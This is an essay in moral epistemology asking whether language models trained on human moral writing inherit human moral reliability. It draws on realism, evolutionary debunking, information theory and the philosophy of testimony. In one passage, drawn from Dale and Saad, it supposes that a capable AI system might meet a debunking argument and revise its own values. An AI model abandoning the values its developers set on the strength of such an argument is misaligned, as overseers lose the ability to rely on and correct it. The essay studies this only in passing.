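# Whether language models trained on human moral text inherit human moral reliability

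## The question, and how language models are trained on moral text

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Some of that writing is about right and wrong, and users ask these models moral questions much as they ask any others. If someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to hurt an animal for fun, the chatbot will almost certainly say that it is and give a reason or two about suffering.

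Most people would agree with a language model that says cruelty to animals is wrong. The puzzle is where the model's answer comes from. It gives that answer because a great many people have written that such cruelty is wrong and very few have written the opposite. A model will also say that iron melts at about 1,538 degrees Celsius because people wrote that. But people wrote that figure because somebody heated iron and measured its melting point, and the result depended on how the iron behaved.

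With cruelty, it is much less clear that a model's answer can be traced to anything beyond human opinion. If the wrongness of cruelty did not help cause the belief that cruelty is wrong, then the model's answer seems to come from human opinion alone. What, if anything, connects the answer to the moral fact?

### Moral facts that cause nothing

A moral fact, as the term is used here, is a fact about right, wrong, good or bad that holds whatever anyone thinks. Moral realists believe that there are such facts. Street (2006), who argues against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, notes that realists can accept that Hitler's depravity depended on his attitudes, since he would not have been morally depraved had he valued peace and human rights. But they hold that, given what he did value, he was depraved regardless of what anyone, including Hitler, thinks about it, now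 or after reflection.

Realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalists identify them with natural facts, as chemists identify water with H2O, and natural facts can cause things. Non-naturalists reject the identification. In *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, Schechter (2023) describes a strong form of non-naturalism, which he calls robust moral realism, a name borrowed from the philosopher David Enoch. It has seven theses: (1) moral sentences purport to state facts; (2) some things have moral properties; (3) the fundamental moral facts do not depend on anyone's mind, language or customs; (4) moral properties are not natural properties, do not reduce to them and are not fully grounded in them; (5) people could have been largely wrong about morality; (6) they are not largely wrong; and (7) many of their moral beliefs are justified. A consequence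 of the fourth thesis is that moral facts cause nothing in the natural world.

The sixth thesis is weaker than it sounds. Schechter counts moral beliefs as reliable if they are true considerably more often than chance would predict. On this thesis, the actual human moral outlook is much closer to the truth than one picked at random from all the coherent outlooks somebody might hold. This leaves room for a good deal of error, and it implies nothing about whether people would still have been right if history had gone differently.

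Together, these theses raise what philosophers call the reliability challenge. If moral facts cause nothing, why should anyone's moral beliefs match them? Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, traces the worry back to the philosophy of mathematics. Hartry Field compared someone who believes in abstract numbers to someone who claims to be right about nearly everything in a remote Nepalese village, though no mechanism connects the claims to the village. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, raised the same challenge for moral and other normative facts, then offered an answer on the realist's behalf. In the version from his later book that Lutz quotes, normative judgments correlate with normative truths, but the truths don't cause the judgments, and the judgments don't make the truths true, because the truths are independent of them.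 The realist so far has no explanation for this striking correlation.

The word "striking" matters here because many improbable things need no explanation. Schechter gives the example of tossing a coin a hundred times. Every sequence is equally unlikely, and a jumble of heads and tails needs no explanation, but a hundred heads would, as would a sequence that spelled out the first lines of *Hamlet* in Morse code. On the robust realist's picture, widespread moral accuracy looks more like the *Hamlet* case. Schechter treats this as a drawback of the theory, though a theory can have a drawback and still be the best available.

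Intuitionists reply that people simply see that kicking a cat is wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* treats this as the non-naturalist's standard response. But ordinary seeing works because the thing seen affects the eye. If wrongness affects nothing, it would be a "cosmic coincidence", a phrase the entry takes from the recent literature, for intuitions to match it. Lutz thinks philosophers have overrated this reliability challenge. In his view, it exposes a gap in the realist's metaphysics, but the deeper trouble comes from the requirement that a person who knows something must believe it, in some suitable sense, because it is so. On either diagnosis, the realist needs some connection between the belief and the fact.

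Schechter thinks the most promising reply is that a third factor both shapes moral beliefs and makes or guarantees some of the matching moral facts, so that the two agree without either causing the other. Beliefs about the future work in a similar way. A publisher's present arrangements explain both today's belief that tomorrow's newspaper will appear and the newspaper's appearance, so the belief is not true by accident, even though tomorrow's newspaper cannot cause it. Realists have proposed several third factors for morality (Enoch's is based on the value of survival). This report uses "the human link" to mean whatever non-accidental match exists between human moral beliefs and moral facts.

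Street doubts, on evolutionary grounds, that realists can account for any such link. Creatures who saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. This would explain why people nearly everywhere think well of looking after children and returning favours, and the explanation doesn't require those judgments to be true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, apply arguments of this kind to AI alignment, the problem of getting capable AI systems to act on the right values. They argue that debunking arguments threaten the assumption that people know which values those are, and constrain what could count as a solution. They also argue that such arguments make a solution harder to put into practice, because a capable system might encounter one and change its values in response. On their account, even an unsound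 argument can matter if it lowers someone's confidence or if an AI system acts on it.

Dale and Saad focus mostly on which values an AI system should act on and how those values might shift. A further question is whether a model picks up whatever moral reliability its human teachers have. To ask it, we need to know roughly what the teaching consists of.

### What each stage of training rewards

Developers begin with a very large collection of text, the corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. If the corpus usually continues "tormenting a cat for fun is" with words like "cruel"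 and "wrong", the model learns to do the same.

At this stage, a model is rewarded for predicting the text accurately, even when the text is a villain's monologue from a novel. True sentences get no extra weight for being true, and they influence the model only to the extent that people wrote them down. Nobody needs to label the moral sentences, either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier work in which researchers recovered families of moral concern from models' internal activity, and takes this work to suggest that statistical learning on this scale can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral supervision.

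After this stage, a model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may produce five more, as an exam paper would. So developers pair prompts with answers they regard as good, and train the model to predict those answers by much the same procedure. If someone includes a reply about euthanasia that they consider careful, the model learns to reproduce that person's idea of a careful reply. These first two stages make up imitation training.

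The next stage is approval training. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, a judge (a person or another AI model) picks a preferred answer, and training then makes answers like that one more likely. Dale and Saad say this method is attractive because judging a performance is often easier than giving one. They give the example of a system that learned to do a backflip from a thousand bits of feedback about which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

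A judge can see whether a backflip has been done, but can't see in the same way whether an answer about euthanasia is right. The judge may prefer one answer because it is right, or only because it is polite, familiar or in line with the judge's own opinions, and the training signal is the same in each case. Developers have stricter signals for some subjects, such as mathematics and programming, where they train models on problems whose solutions a computer can check. No such checker exists for contested moral questions.

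### The inheritance argument

Someone who hopes that models share human moral reliability could reason as follows. Realists such as Schechter and Enoch hold the first premise, and one would have to add the other two to extend the argument from people to a model.

1. Human moral beliefs have a reliable link to moral facts.
2. Human moral text carries that reliability.
3. Training preserves it.
4. So the model's moral outputs have a reliable link to moral facts.

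The link in the conclusion would be inherited, meaning that it would exist only because the model learned from people who have the human link. Premise 1 has to be slightly stronger than Schechter's sixth thesis. A match that beats chance could still be lucky, and luck would not reliably pass from people to the model, so the premise has to mean that the match is non-accidental.

Premise 2 needs scrutiny because what people write can differ from what they believe. Schechter's claim about reliability concerns what people believe "at least upon reflection and discussion", which he suggests taking to be the general consensus of people now living. A corpus gathered from the internet and books, however, includes sermons, satire, propaganda, quarrels and the opinions of the dead, and it contains far more text from some countries than from others. People with largely true moral beliefs could therefore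 leave a misleading record of them. Even a sincere record raises the question of what a learner gets from testimony, that is, from another person's word that something is wrong.

Premise 3 requires conditional reliability, meaning that training on mostly true inputs must yield mostly true outputs. Nothing in the training procedure measures closeness to the moral facts, but that alone does not refute the premise. When a model learns to predict ordinary text, nothing measures closeness to the melting point of iron either, and models still state it correctly because the text is correct and the model retains enough of it. Training could still fail to meet the condition because a model retains its corpus only in compressed form, blends authors who disagree, and then undergoes approval training, which rewards whatever the judges like.

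Schechter separates the question of how people's moral thinking yields true beliefs from the question of how people came to think in a way that does this. The reliability challenge is about the second question. If premises 2 and 3 hold, a model whose moral outputs are mostly true has them because it learned from people whose moral beliefs are mostly true. Realists then have to explain only how people came to be reliable, which they already had to do. If either premise fails, human reliability does not explain the model's accuracy, and the match between its answers and the moral facts needs a separate explanation.

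The rival conclusion is that the model is tied only to what people believe. A model trained on text from a society that enjoys bear-baiting and sees no harm in it would presumably defend bear-baiting, even though, according to a moral realist, the moral facts would be the same. Something similar happens in actual models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing on language models, reports studies that found systematic Western bias, with models reproducing the culturally dominant norms of their training corpora.

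But a defender of the inheritance argument can accept all of this. A photograph of a thermometer has no contact of its own with the weather. It shows the wrong temperature if the thermometer is broken, but if the thermometer works, anyone can read the temperature off the photograph. Establishing the rival conclusion therefore requires showing that copying cannot pass on the kind of link that human moral judgment has to moral truth, or that this particular copying spoils it. The fact that the model learned everything from people is not enough.

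Test scores will not settle whether language models inherit human moral reliability. Researchers can measure a model's agreement with humans (how often its moral verdicts match people's), but they have no neutral way to measure its moral accuracy (how often its verdicts match the moral facts), because any answer key depends on somebody's moral beliefs. A model would likely show high agreement whether the inheritance argument is sound or the rival conclusion is true.

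Both sides of this debate accept premise 1, which says that there are moral facts of the kind robust realists describe and that people have some non-accidental grasp of them. We should grant it for the sake of argument, though many philosophers would not. An anti-realist would also put the question differently. On the kind of constructivist view Street describes, what a person has reason to do depends on which judgments she would still hold in reflective equilibrium, roughly, after she had thought them through and made them cohere. A model tied to people's attitudes would then be tied to what makes claims about their reasons true. The worry would be whose attitudes the model had learned, and whether it had learned the ones they hold today or the ones they would hold after reflection.

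Even if constructivism is true, a model that faithfully copied a person's moral beliefs could copy her mistakes. Dale and Saad give the example of a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up the belief if she reflected on it with full information. A philosopher who thinks there are no moral facts would say that neither the person nor the model has anything to be reliable about.

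## What links human moral beliefs to moral facts, and how much of the link a copy keeps

How much moral reliability a language model can inherit depends on how much people have. Third-factor accounts, the kind of reply Schechter found most promising, differ in detail, but in each of them a natural fact, N, causes people to hold a moral belief, B, and also makes or guarantees the matching moral fact, F.

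N causes B, and a biologist could study how. N's relation to F is different. A burn is bad because it hurts, and philosophers call this relation grounding to distinguish it from causation, such as a burn causing a scar. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) follows the philosopher Selim Berker in reading third-factor accounts this way. On this reading, natural selection gave people a moral sense that tracks certain natural facts, and those facts at least partly ground the moral ones. Robust realists deny that natural facts fully ground moral facts. On their view, a moral principle that holds independently, such as that pain is bad, is also needed.

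Enoch explains the link between moral beliefs and moral facts through survival. Natural selection favoured creatures who thought well of whatever helped them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, whatever anyone thinks, then the beliefs that selection encouraged, such as "it is good to feed children", will tend to be true. This explanation does not require goodness to have influenced selection. Enoch calls the match a pre-established harmony, borrowing Leibniz's idea of two clocks that keep the same time because their maker set them that way.

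Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* assumes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food, or took pleasure in their children's welfare, pursued these things harder and left more descendants. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. So most of the things they came to value in this way are good, because they are pleasant. In Skarsaune's words, evolution "has created value and the corresponding attitudes, simultaneously". Evolution determined which things are pleasant, though it didn't make pleasure good. Skarsaune adds that if pleasure and pain lack this value, many of our beliefs are false anyway, including the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin.

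Erik Wielenberg's account concerns rights. Summaries differ on the factor he uses to link moral beliefs to moral facts. Koon says it is consciousness, while Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, says he starts from the assumption that creatures like us have rights. *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, a critical discussion from Moral Apologetics, combines the two. On its reading, evolution produced our cognitive faculties, and having such faculties is enough for having rights, so anyone who can believe that she has rights does have them.

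Critics object that these accounts assume the kind of moral claim that is in dispute. Vavova compares this to answering an optometrist who doubts your colour vision by pointing out that a chair is blue and looks blue to you. We can set this objection aside because we are granting that people have some link of this kind.

The link may hold for only some moral beliefs, though. Skarsaune thinks evolution pushed people towards the truth where its influence was strongest, on matters such as health, happiness and social standing. Elsewhere it may have pushed them away from the truth, for instance by inclining them to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Vavova describes the third-factor reply in similar terms, as the claim that the beliefs evolution favoured overlap only partly with the true ones, but enough for people to correct some of their other beliefs.

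N caused people to have moral beliefs, people wrote some of them down, and a language model learned from what they wrote. On a third-factor account, neither the model nor the people who wrote the text have been in contact with wrongness, so the lack of contact isn't an objection to the model alone. The people are only closer to N than the model is. Whether that matters depends on what exactly is linked to the moral facts.

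### Which links a copy can keep

Suppose a mother writes that it is bad for a child to go hungry, and a model later produces the same sentence. If the sentence was true when she wrote it, it is still true when the model produces it, just as it would be in a printed book, even though the model has never been hungry and has no evolutionary ancestors. Enoch and Skarsaune both explain the match between moral beliefs and moral facts by a relation between what people came to believe and what is good. We can call this relation a content link. An accurate copy of the content therefore keeps the match.

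Wielenberg's account also contains what we can call a faculty link. On this account, a person who believes "I have rights" can't be mistaken, because she could not hold the belief without the faculties that give her rights. The guarantee depends on her having those faculties, so copying the sentence does not preserve it. Similarly, anyone who says "I am alive" is right, but an answering machine can play the same words after she has died.

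If humans have rights, the sentence "humans have rights" is still true when a model repeats it. The sentence "I have rights" may not be, because "I" then refers to the model and not to the people it learned the sentence from.

A model may have the relevant faculties too. The sentence would then be true because of the model's own faculties, and human reliability would have nothing to do with it. But the model's producing the sentence would be very poor evidence that it is true, because a model without those faculties could learn to produce the same sentence from the same text.

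A similar problem can arise without the word "I". Skarsaune points out that people who enjoy opera have more reason to go than people who don't. Suppose an opera lover writes "you should spend the evening at the opera" to friends who share her taste. A model that repeats her advice to someone who can't stand opera has copied her words without the shared taste that made them true. A copy keeps the match only if it also keeps the conditions under which the original was true, and moral advice often leaves such conditions unstated. For example, "Always tell your parents the truth" may be good advice from someone whose parents were kind, and bad advice for a teenager whose father is violent.

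People can also use their faculties on new cases. When a nurse meets a medical procedure that nobody has written about, she judges it afresh, and whatever kept her earlier judgments in line with the facts may do so again. A model has to extend a pattern it found in old text. If it has learned only a list of verdicts, it has no link to the facts about cases outside the list. It might do much better if it has learned the considerations behind the verdicts, such as whether someone gets hurt and whether they agreed to it. Which of these a model learns is an empirical question.

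Koon argues that something shaped by selection for one task will usually be useless at another task chosen at random. The heart, for example, circulates blood and incidentally keeps a rhythm, but it can't do arithmetic. Koon takes this as a reason for pessimism about the human moral sense, which seems to have evolved to help people cooperate. The same argument could apply to a language model, since its early training selects for predicting text.

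However, Koon allows that more specific knowledge can overturn this presumption. Someone who knew only that bark protects trees wouldn't expect it to relieve a headache, but someone who knew that willow bark contains salicin, the compound from which aspirin derives, might. For a language model, the specific knowledge would be that the text it learned to predict is full of true moral claims. That claim rests on premises 1 and 2 of the inheritance argument, that people are morally reliable and that their text carries this reliability.

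Without those premises, even an excellent copy is worth little as a guide to moral facts. Koon imagines aliens called the Transarcturians, who feel strongly that certain regions of their planet are forbidden. Human visitors conjecture that the regions once held radioactive thorium, which caused mutations in the aliens' eggs and sperm, so natural selection favoured those who felt an urge to stay away. The thorium has since decayed into lead, but the aliens still regard entering as wrong. Their philosophers argue about whether to minimise the total time spent there or to treat staying out as a duty that other duties can outweigh.

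A model trained on the Transarcturian library would presumably generate text describing the regions as forbidden and contributing to the philosophers' argument with some subtlety. Its answers might match the aliens' beliefs about everything. But Koon concludes that the aliens themselves lose their justification for these beliefs once they hear the visitors' explanation.

### A chain with two steps

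We are assuming that human moral beliefs match the moral facts better than the Transarcturians' do, but the match is imperfect, and so is the model's copy of human beliefs. How reliable does that leave the model's moral beliefs?

The philosopher Fred Dretske addressed a general form of this question in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). According to his "Xerox principle", if A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A carries the information that C. You can find out what a letter says from a photocopy of a photocopy. Dretske saw that this works only if carrying information is all or nothing, so on his definition a signal carries the information that something is so only if its probability, given the signal, is 1. With a lower threshold, each copy could meet it while errors built up, until the last copy was useless.

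Two links that each hold nearly all the time may give no link at all when joined. For example, nearly everything in a zoo's penguin house is a bird, and nearly all birds can fly, but it doesn't follow that anything in the penguin house can fly.

Dretske's standard for carrying information seems too strict for moral beliefs. It requires a signal to make a fact certain, and people's believing that something is wrong doesn't make it certain that it is. Most human moral beliefs would therefore carry no information about the moral facts, and a model would have nothing to inherit. The standard also gives an odd result for basic moral truths. Most realists think that if torturing someone for fun is wrong, it could not have been otherwise. The probability that it is wrong is then 1 given any signal, so even an unrelated signal, such as a parrot's squawk, carries the information that it is wrong.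 A useful measure of inheritance must allow for partial success and cover many questions at once.

Suppose people agree on the answers to 100 yes/no moral questions and are right about 80 of them. A model gives the same answer as people on 90 of the questions and the opposite answer on the other ten, so on those ten it is right exactly when people are wrong.

| Where the model's ten departures fall | Model's accuracy |
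|---|---|
| All on questions that people got right | 70% |
| Independently of whether people were right | 74% |
| Five on human mistakes, five on correct answers | 80% |
| All on human mistakes | 90% |

The 74% figure comes from spreading the ten departures proportionally across correct and mistaken human answers. Eight replace correct answers with wrong ones and two fix mistakes, which gives 80 − 8 + 2 = 74. In general, if people are right with probability a and the model agrees with them with probability g, independently of whether they are right, the model's accuracy is ag + (1 − a)(1 − g).

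Independent departures reduce accuracy here because people are right more often than they are wrong, so a random change is more likely to spoil an answer than to fix one. The loss also accumulates with each copy. If a second model learned from the first, agreed with it 90% of the time and again departed at random, it would be right on about 69% of the questions. Further copies would drift towards 50%, the accuracy of tossing a coin. Dretske set his standard high enough to avoid this loss.

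Real departures are unlikely to be independent of human error, since some questions are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that people are right about 49 of 50 easy questions and 31 of 50 hard ones, again 80 in total. If the model's ten departures fall at random among the hard questions only, its expected accuracy is 77.6%, which is better than 74% but worse than the 80% it would get by copying people exactly. Random departures help only on questions where people are wrong more often than right, as they might be when a whole society shares a prejudice.

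Many moral questions also have answers that come in degrees. Researchers might ask people and a model to rate how seriously wrong each of a hundred acts is, and then compute the correlation between the two sets of ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that there is no such tendency. Let r1 be the correlation between the facts and people's ratings, and r2 the correlation between people's ratings and the model's, the only one of the two that researchers can measure. The lowest possible correlation between the model's ratings and the facts is then

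r1·r2 − √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²)).

We can picture the formula geometrically by treating the facts, people's ratings and the model's ratings as three arrows, where the correlation between any two is the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If people are 37 degrees from the facts, and the model is a further 37 degrees in the same direction, then the model is 74 degrees from the facts, which is a correlation of about 0.28. If both correlations are 0.7, the two angles add up to slightly more than 91 degrees, and the lowest possible correlation between the model and the facts is −0.02. So a model could agree fairly well with people, and people fairly well with the facts, even though the model has no tendency to agree with the facts.

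Two models can agree equally well with people's moral ratings even if one tracks the moral facts much better than the other. Suppose the moral facts and a shared prejudice unrelated to them completely account for people's ratings, which have a correlation of 0.8 with the facts and 0.6 with the prejudice. A model whose ratings have a correlation of 0.28 with the facts and 0.96 with the prejudice would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.8 with people, although it has mostly learned their prejudice. A second model that matched the facts perfectly and ignored the prejudice would also have a correlation of 0.8 with people, so researchers who measured only agreement would give both models the same score.

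High agreement between a model and people guarantees even less when people's own ratings correlate weakly with the moral facts. The model's ratings are certain to correlate positively with the facts only if the squares of the other two correlations, between people and the facts and between the model and people, add up to more than 1. If people's ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with the facts, a model could have a correlation of 0.95 with people and still have none with the facts. Schechter's claim that people are reliable is too modest to rule this out, so a defender of the inheritance argument can't assume that people's ratings correlate strongly with the facts.

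These are worst cases. If the model's departures from people's answers are unrelated to people's errors, its correlation with the facts is r1·r2, or 0.64 when both correlations are 0.8. Anyone who expects a higher correlation has to explain how a model that learned from people's answers could selectively depart from the wrong ones.

### What the text can supply

Information theory sets a limit on such explanations, known as the data processing inequality. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, so that once you know Y, Z tells you nothing further about X. The inequality then states that Z carries no more information about X than Y does:

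I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit, the information gained from the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. If a photograph is too blurred to tell two number plates apart, enlarging it won't reveal which one was on the car.

In our case X is the correct set of answers to moral questions, Y is the text and Z is the model's output. The inequality concerns only how much you can learn about one variable from another, so it doesn't require moral facts to cause anything. But on the realist's view the basic moral truths don't vary, so the probabilities need some interpreting. We can take them to represent our uncertainty about which of many coherent sets of answers is correct, and ask how much the text, or the model, would reduce it.

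Suppose for simplicity that yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and that people err equally often in either direction. Then an answer that is right 80% of the time carries about 0.28 bits of information about each question, and one that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits. A model that had only people's agreed verdicts to go on should therefore not be expected to reach the 90% in the last row of the table. Its best policy would be to copy every verdict and be right 80% of the time. If it reversed one verdict in ten, it would have to choose which ones blindly, and its expected accuracy would fall to 74%, though it might do better by luck.

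A real corpus contains a great deal more than agreed verdicts. It contains people's reasons and disagreements, along with facts about the world that bear on moral questions. A model can therefore do better than any of the people it learned from. Imagine a corpus by a nurse, a soldier and a farmer, and ninety yes/no questions, thirty each about medicine, war and the treatment of animals. Each writer is always right about her own subject and does no better than a coin toss on the other two, so she gets about sixty right. A model that had learned whose word to take on which subject would get all ninety right. (Averaging many people's views can produce gains in another way, by cancelling out some of their errors.)

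The model would still have taken each of those answers from somebody. If all three writers were only guessing on ten more questions, and nothing else in the text bore on them, the model could only guess too. The inequality limits the model to what all the text together reveals about the facts, not to what the best individual writer knows. Much of what the text reveals may be scattered across people who have never read one another.

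Sometimes the model would have to combine what different people wrote. Suppose one writer says it is wrong to cause needless pain, and a biologist with no interest in ethics reports that lobsters feel pain. A model could conclude that there is something wrong with boiling lobsters alive, even if neither writer had thought of it. This is the kind of correction Vavova has in mind when she says people could use secure moral beliefs to revise the others. It also shows why a model may not depend on moral verdicts alone. If pain is the third factor, the model learns about N directly from text about what causes pain.

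But a text can contain information that doesn't help a model trained on it. If people in a village got every yes/no moral question wrong, their answers would carry as much information as those of people who were always right, since you could recover the truth by reversing each one. You would have to know to reverse them, though, and the village's writings might contain no evidence of that. A model trained to imitate the villagers would repeat their answers and be wrong every time.

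The argument from the data processing inequality assumes that a model's training text is its only connection to the moral facts. But if people can work out moral truths by reasoning alone, perhaps a model can too, just as a calculator can give the product of two large numbers even if nobody has ever written it down. The argument would then not apply, but the model's accuracy would not be inherited in the relevant sense either, because it would depend partly on the model's own reasoning.

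Agreement with people is still useful evidence, because the closer the agreement, the closer the model's accuracy must be to people's own. If the people a model learned from are right about 80 questions in a hundred, and the model agrees with them on 99, it must be right about at least 79 and at most 81. But if we want a model to be more accurate than the people it learned from, more agreement may be the wrong goal. A model that answered all hundred questions correctly would agree with people on only 80, fewer than the model in the first row of the table, which agreed with people on 90 and was right about 70. Strong agreement with people therefore neither guarantees moral accuracy nor rules it out, because much depends on whether the model disagrees with them where they are wrong or where they are right.

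## What testimony passes on, and whether moral testimony is different

Someone can give a right answer without knowing that it is right. A traveller who correctly guesses that her train leaves at 9:14 still doesn't know when it leaves. Philosophers use "warrant" for the support a true belief needs to count as knowledge. Suppose that people's moral beliefs are often both true and warranted. Would a model that learned from those people have warranted moral beliefs too? Would someone who took the model's word on a moral question have a warranted belief?

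Philosophers have asked similar questions about testimony, which is how people learn from what others tell them. Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine comes from testimony. Nearly all of this philosophical work concerns human speakers and hearers, so extending it to language models takes some care.

### Whether a speaker must know what she tells you

According to the transmission view, you can come to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces much of the view's appeal to an analogy with memory. If you never knew that the bakery shuts at noon, you can't know it today by remembering it. Tyler Burge, whose *Content Preservation* (1993) is one source of the view, also thinks that a hearer can inherit the speaker's reasons. If a mathematician proves a theorem and tells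 you that it is true, your belief rests on her proof, even if you couldn't follow any of it.

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, and Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* quotes it in full. Stella, a schoolteacher, is a creationist who bases her belief on faith and admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. But she thinks a teacher should teach what the evidence supports, so she consults reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and now seem to know this, although Stella neither knows nor believes it.

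Defenders of the transmission view can reply that someone earlier in the chain knew, such as the biologists behind Stella's books. In response, Carter and Nickel imagine three devout physicists who share a religious belief that would be false if a certain particle existed. One of them observes the particle and writes up the finding for *Nature*. The other two, acting as referees, replicate the result. Stella then teaches it in her physics class. None of the physicists believes the result, so nobody in the chain knows it, yet her students seem to know it. Burge responds to such cases by saying that the chain knows collectively. Carter and Nickel think he needs an independent reason for saying so. People can learn from a scientific instrument that gives its readings in English, and nobody thinks this requires the instrument to know anything.

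*Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* (Jones, 2025) retells another of Lackey's cases, in which the speaker believes what he says but isn't justified in believing it. Hans has had brain surgery, and the hospital wrongly tells him that the operation will make him hallucinate trees. On his way home he sees a real tree in the park and tells his friend Bruno about it. Hans believes the tree is there, but he isn't justified, because he has good reason to distrust his eyes. Bruno has heard nothing about the operation, and he seems to learn from Hans that the tree is there.

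Lackey concludes that learning from testimony depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, whatever the speaker believes. In a review of Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) accepts that Stella's students gain knowledge but doubts that her beliefs are irrelevant. If the students found out why Stella rejects what she teaches, some might come to share her view, which suggests that they had been assuming she believed her own lessons. Zimmerman also points out that people like Stella are rare. People much more often care about the truth when forming beliefs and about practical effects when deciding what to say. This casts some doubt on premise 2 of the inheritance argument, that human moral text carries human moral reliability, because a corpus records only what people said.

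### Reliable if the inputs are

If a statement's reliability is what matters, we need to know how reliability survives when one statement depends on others. Alvin Goldman held in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Memory and reasoning don't quite fit this description. Memory can work well and still preserve a belief that was false from the start, and good reasoning can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. Goldman therefore called a process conditionally reliable if a sufficient proportion of the beliefs it produces are true, given that the beliefs it starts from are true.

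A belief isn't knowledge just because the last step in the reasoning behind it was sound. Suppose someone uses last year's timetable to work out when she will reach Leeds, and makes no mistakes in the calculation. She reasoned as well as anyone could from what she already believed. But Goldman thinks the whole process that led to a belief must have been sound for it to be knowledge.

Goldman's definition covers only cases where the inputs are true, but human moral text is at best mostly true. Valid deduction is perfectly conditionally reliable, since true premises always give a true conclusion. But if an argument needs 20 premises, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true, and so guarantee the conclusion, is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Because some of the text is false, premise 3 of the inheritance argument, that training preserves reliability,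 requires more than conditional reliability.

Goldman was also writing about beliefs inside one person's head, and the sentences in a corpus aren't beliefs. *Dependent reliability* (2022) argues that his definition needs substantial revision, partly so that it can cover inputs other than beliefs. Sanford Goldberg's *Relying on Others* extends Goldman's definition to testimony, on the principle of "garbage in, garbage out". On Goldberg's account, the process that produces a hearer's belief includes whatever went on in the speaker's mind. In one of his cases, Fred, who is normally truthful, makes up a story about where Barney has been all day. Wilma believes the story, and by luck it is true. Goldberg says her belief isn't justified, because Fred's part of the process was unreliable.

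Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, objects that testimony differs from memory here. If you form a belief carelessly and remember it later, the carelessness was yours, but Wilma hasn't been careless. A more traditional follower of Goldman could say that her belief is justified but isn't knowledge. Both sides agree that she doesn't know where Barney was, so an unreliable source can deprive someone of knowledge even when she can't detect the problem.

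### Morality learned entirely from testimony

Most philosophers assume that moral testimony must begin with somebody who discovered a moral truth in some other way. Jones considers an alternative he calls testimonial foundationalism. On this view, being told that an act is wrong gives you some justification for believing it, though other evidence can defeat that justification. No other basic source can justify a moral belief, on this view. Jones argues that philosophers have dismissed testimonial foundationalism too quickly, not that it is true.

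He starts with ordinary cases. A young child who hears from a teacher that Jupiter is the largest planet seems justified in believing it, even without evidence that the teacher is reliable. Moral cases can look similar. Jones describes a man on a hiring committee who can't pick up the cues his female colleagues use to recognise sexist applicants. He takes their word for it, and seems to learn a moral fact by doing so.

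Jones argues that testimony is the only basic source of moral knowledge, and cites the absence of moral prodigies as evidence. Mathematics has had Srinivasa Ramanujan and Terence Tao, but no child has written anything like Kant's *Groundwork*. If people reached moral truths by intuition, as many philosophers think they reach mathematical ones, we might expect some children to be brilliant at it. If people have to be told moral truths, we would expect none. Another possible explanation is that children haven't lived long enough. Nobody expects a ten-year-old to write a great novel about marriage either, even though novelists can learn about marriage from sources other than testimony.

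People often complain that language models have only other people's word to go on when they answer moral questions. If Jones were right, the same would be true of everyone, so a child and a language model would have more in common than they seem to.

An obvious objection is that the first person to give moral testimony had nobody to learn from. Jones calls this person Ugg and imagines him telling Grugg that it is wrong to harm other cave dwellers. If Grugg can come to know this only because Ugg already knew it, then Ugg must have learned it without testimony. Jones replies that the objection assumes the transmission view, and that the examples of Stella and Hans show this view to be false. Ugg can give Grugg knowledge that he lacks himself, as long as he is reliable. Jones says he can explain Ugg's reliability by using Enoch's pre-established harmony, or any other explanation that realists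 offer.

This reply seems to move the problem more than solve it. Stella's students can learn about evolution from her because her books trace back to people who examined fossils. Hans's eyes were working, and light from the tree reached them. The devout physicists had equipment that detected the particle. In all these cases, the facts helped determine what the speaker said, even though the speaker lacked belief or justification. If moral facts cause nothing, they didn't help determine what Ugg said. Lackey's cases show that a reliable speaker needn't know that what she says is true, but they don't show that anyone can be reliable about facts that influence nobody. Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, claims to give a counterexample even to the weaker requirement that somebody in the chain have access to a source other than testimony. Even if it works, we would still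 need to explain why Ugg tends to get morality right.

Jones would probably agree, because he separates the question of what justifies moral beliefs from the question of why they are reliable. He thinks every theory of moral justification faces the reliability challenge, so it is no special problem for his. That is a fair defence against rivals who base morality on intuition or perception. It also suits the inheritance argument, whose first premise is that people are reliable.

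However, Ugg's reliability does Grugg's children little good if Grugg mishears Ugg or tells them only the parts that suit him. By Goldman's standard, every later step must also be conditionally reliable. Thousands of years of such steps separate the first moral testimony from a language model, and the model's training adds several more.

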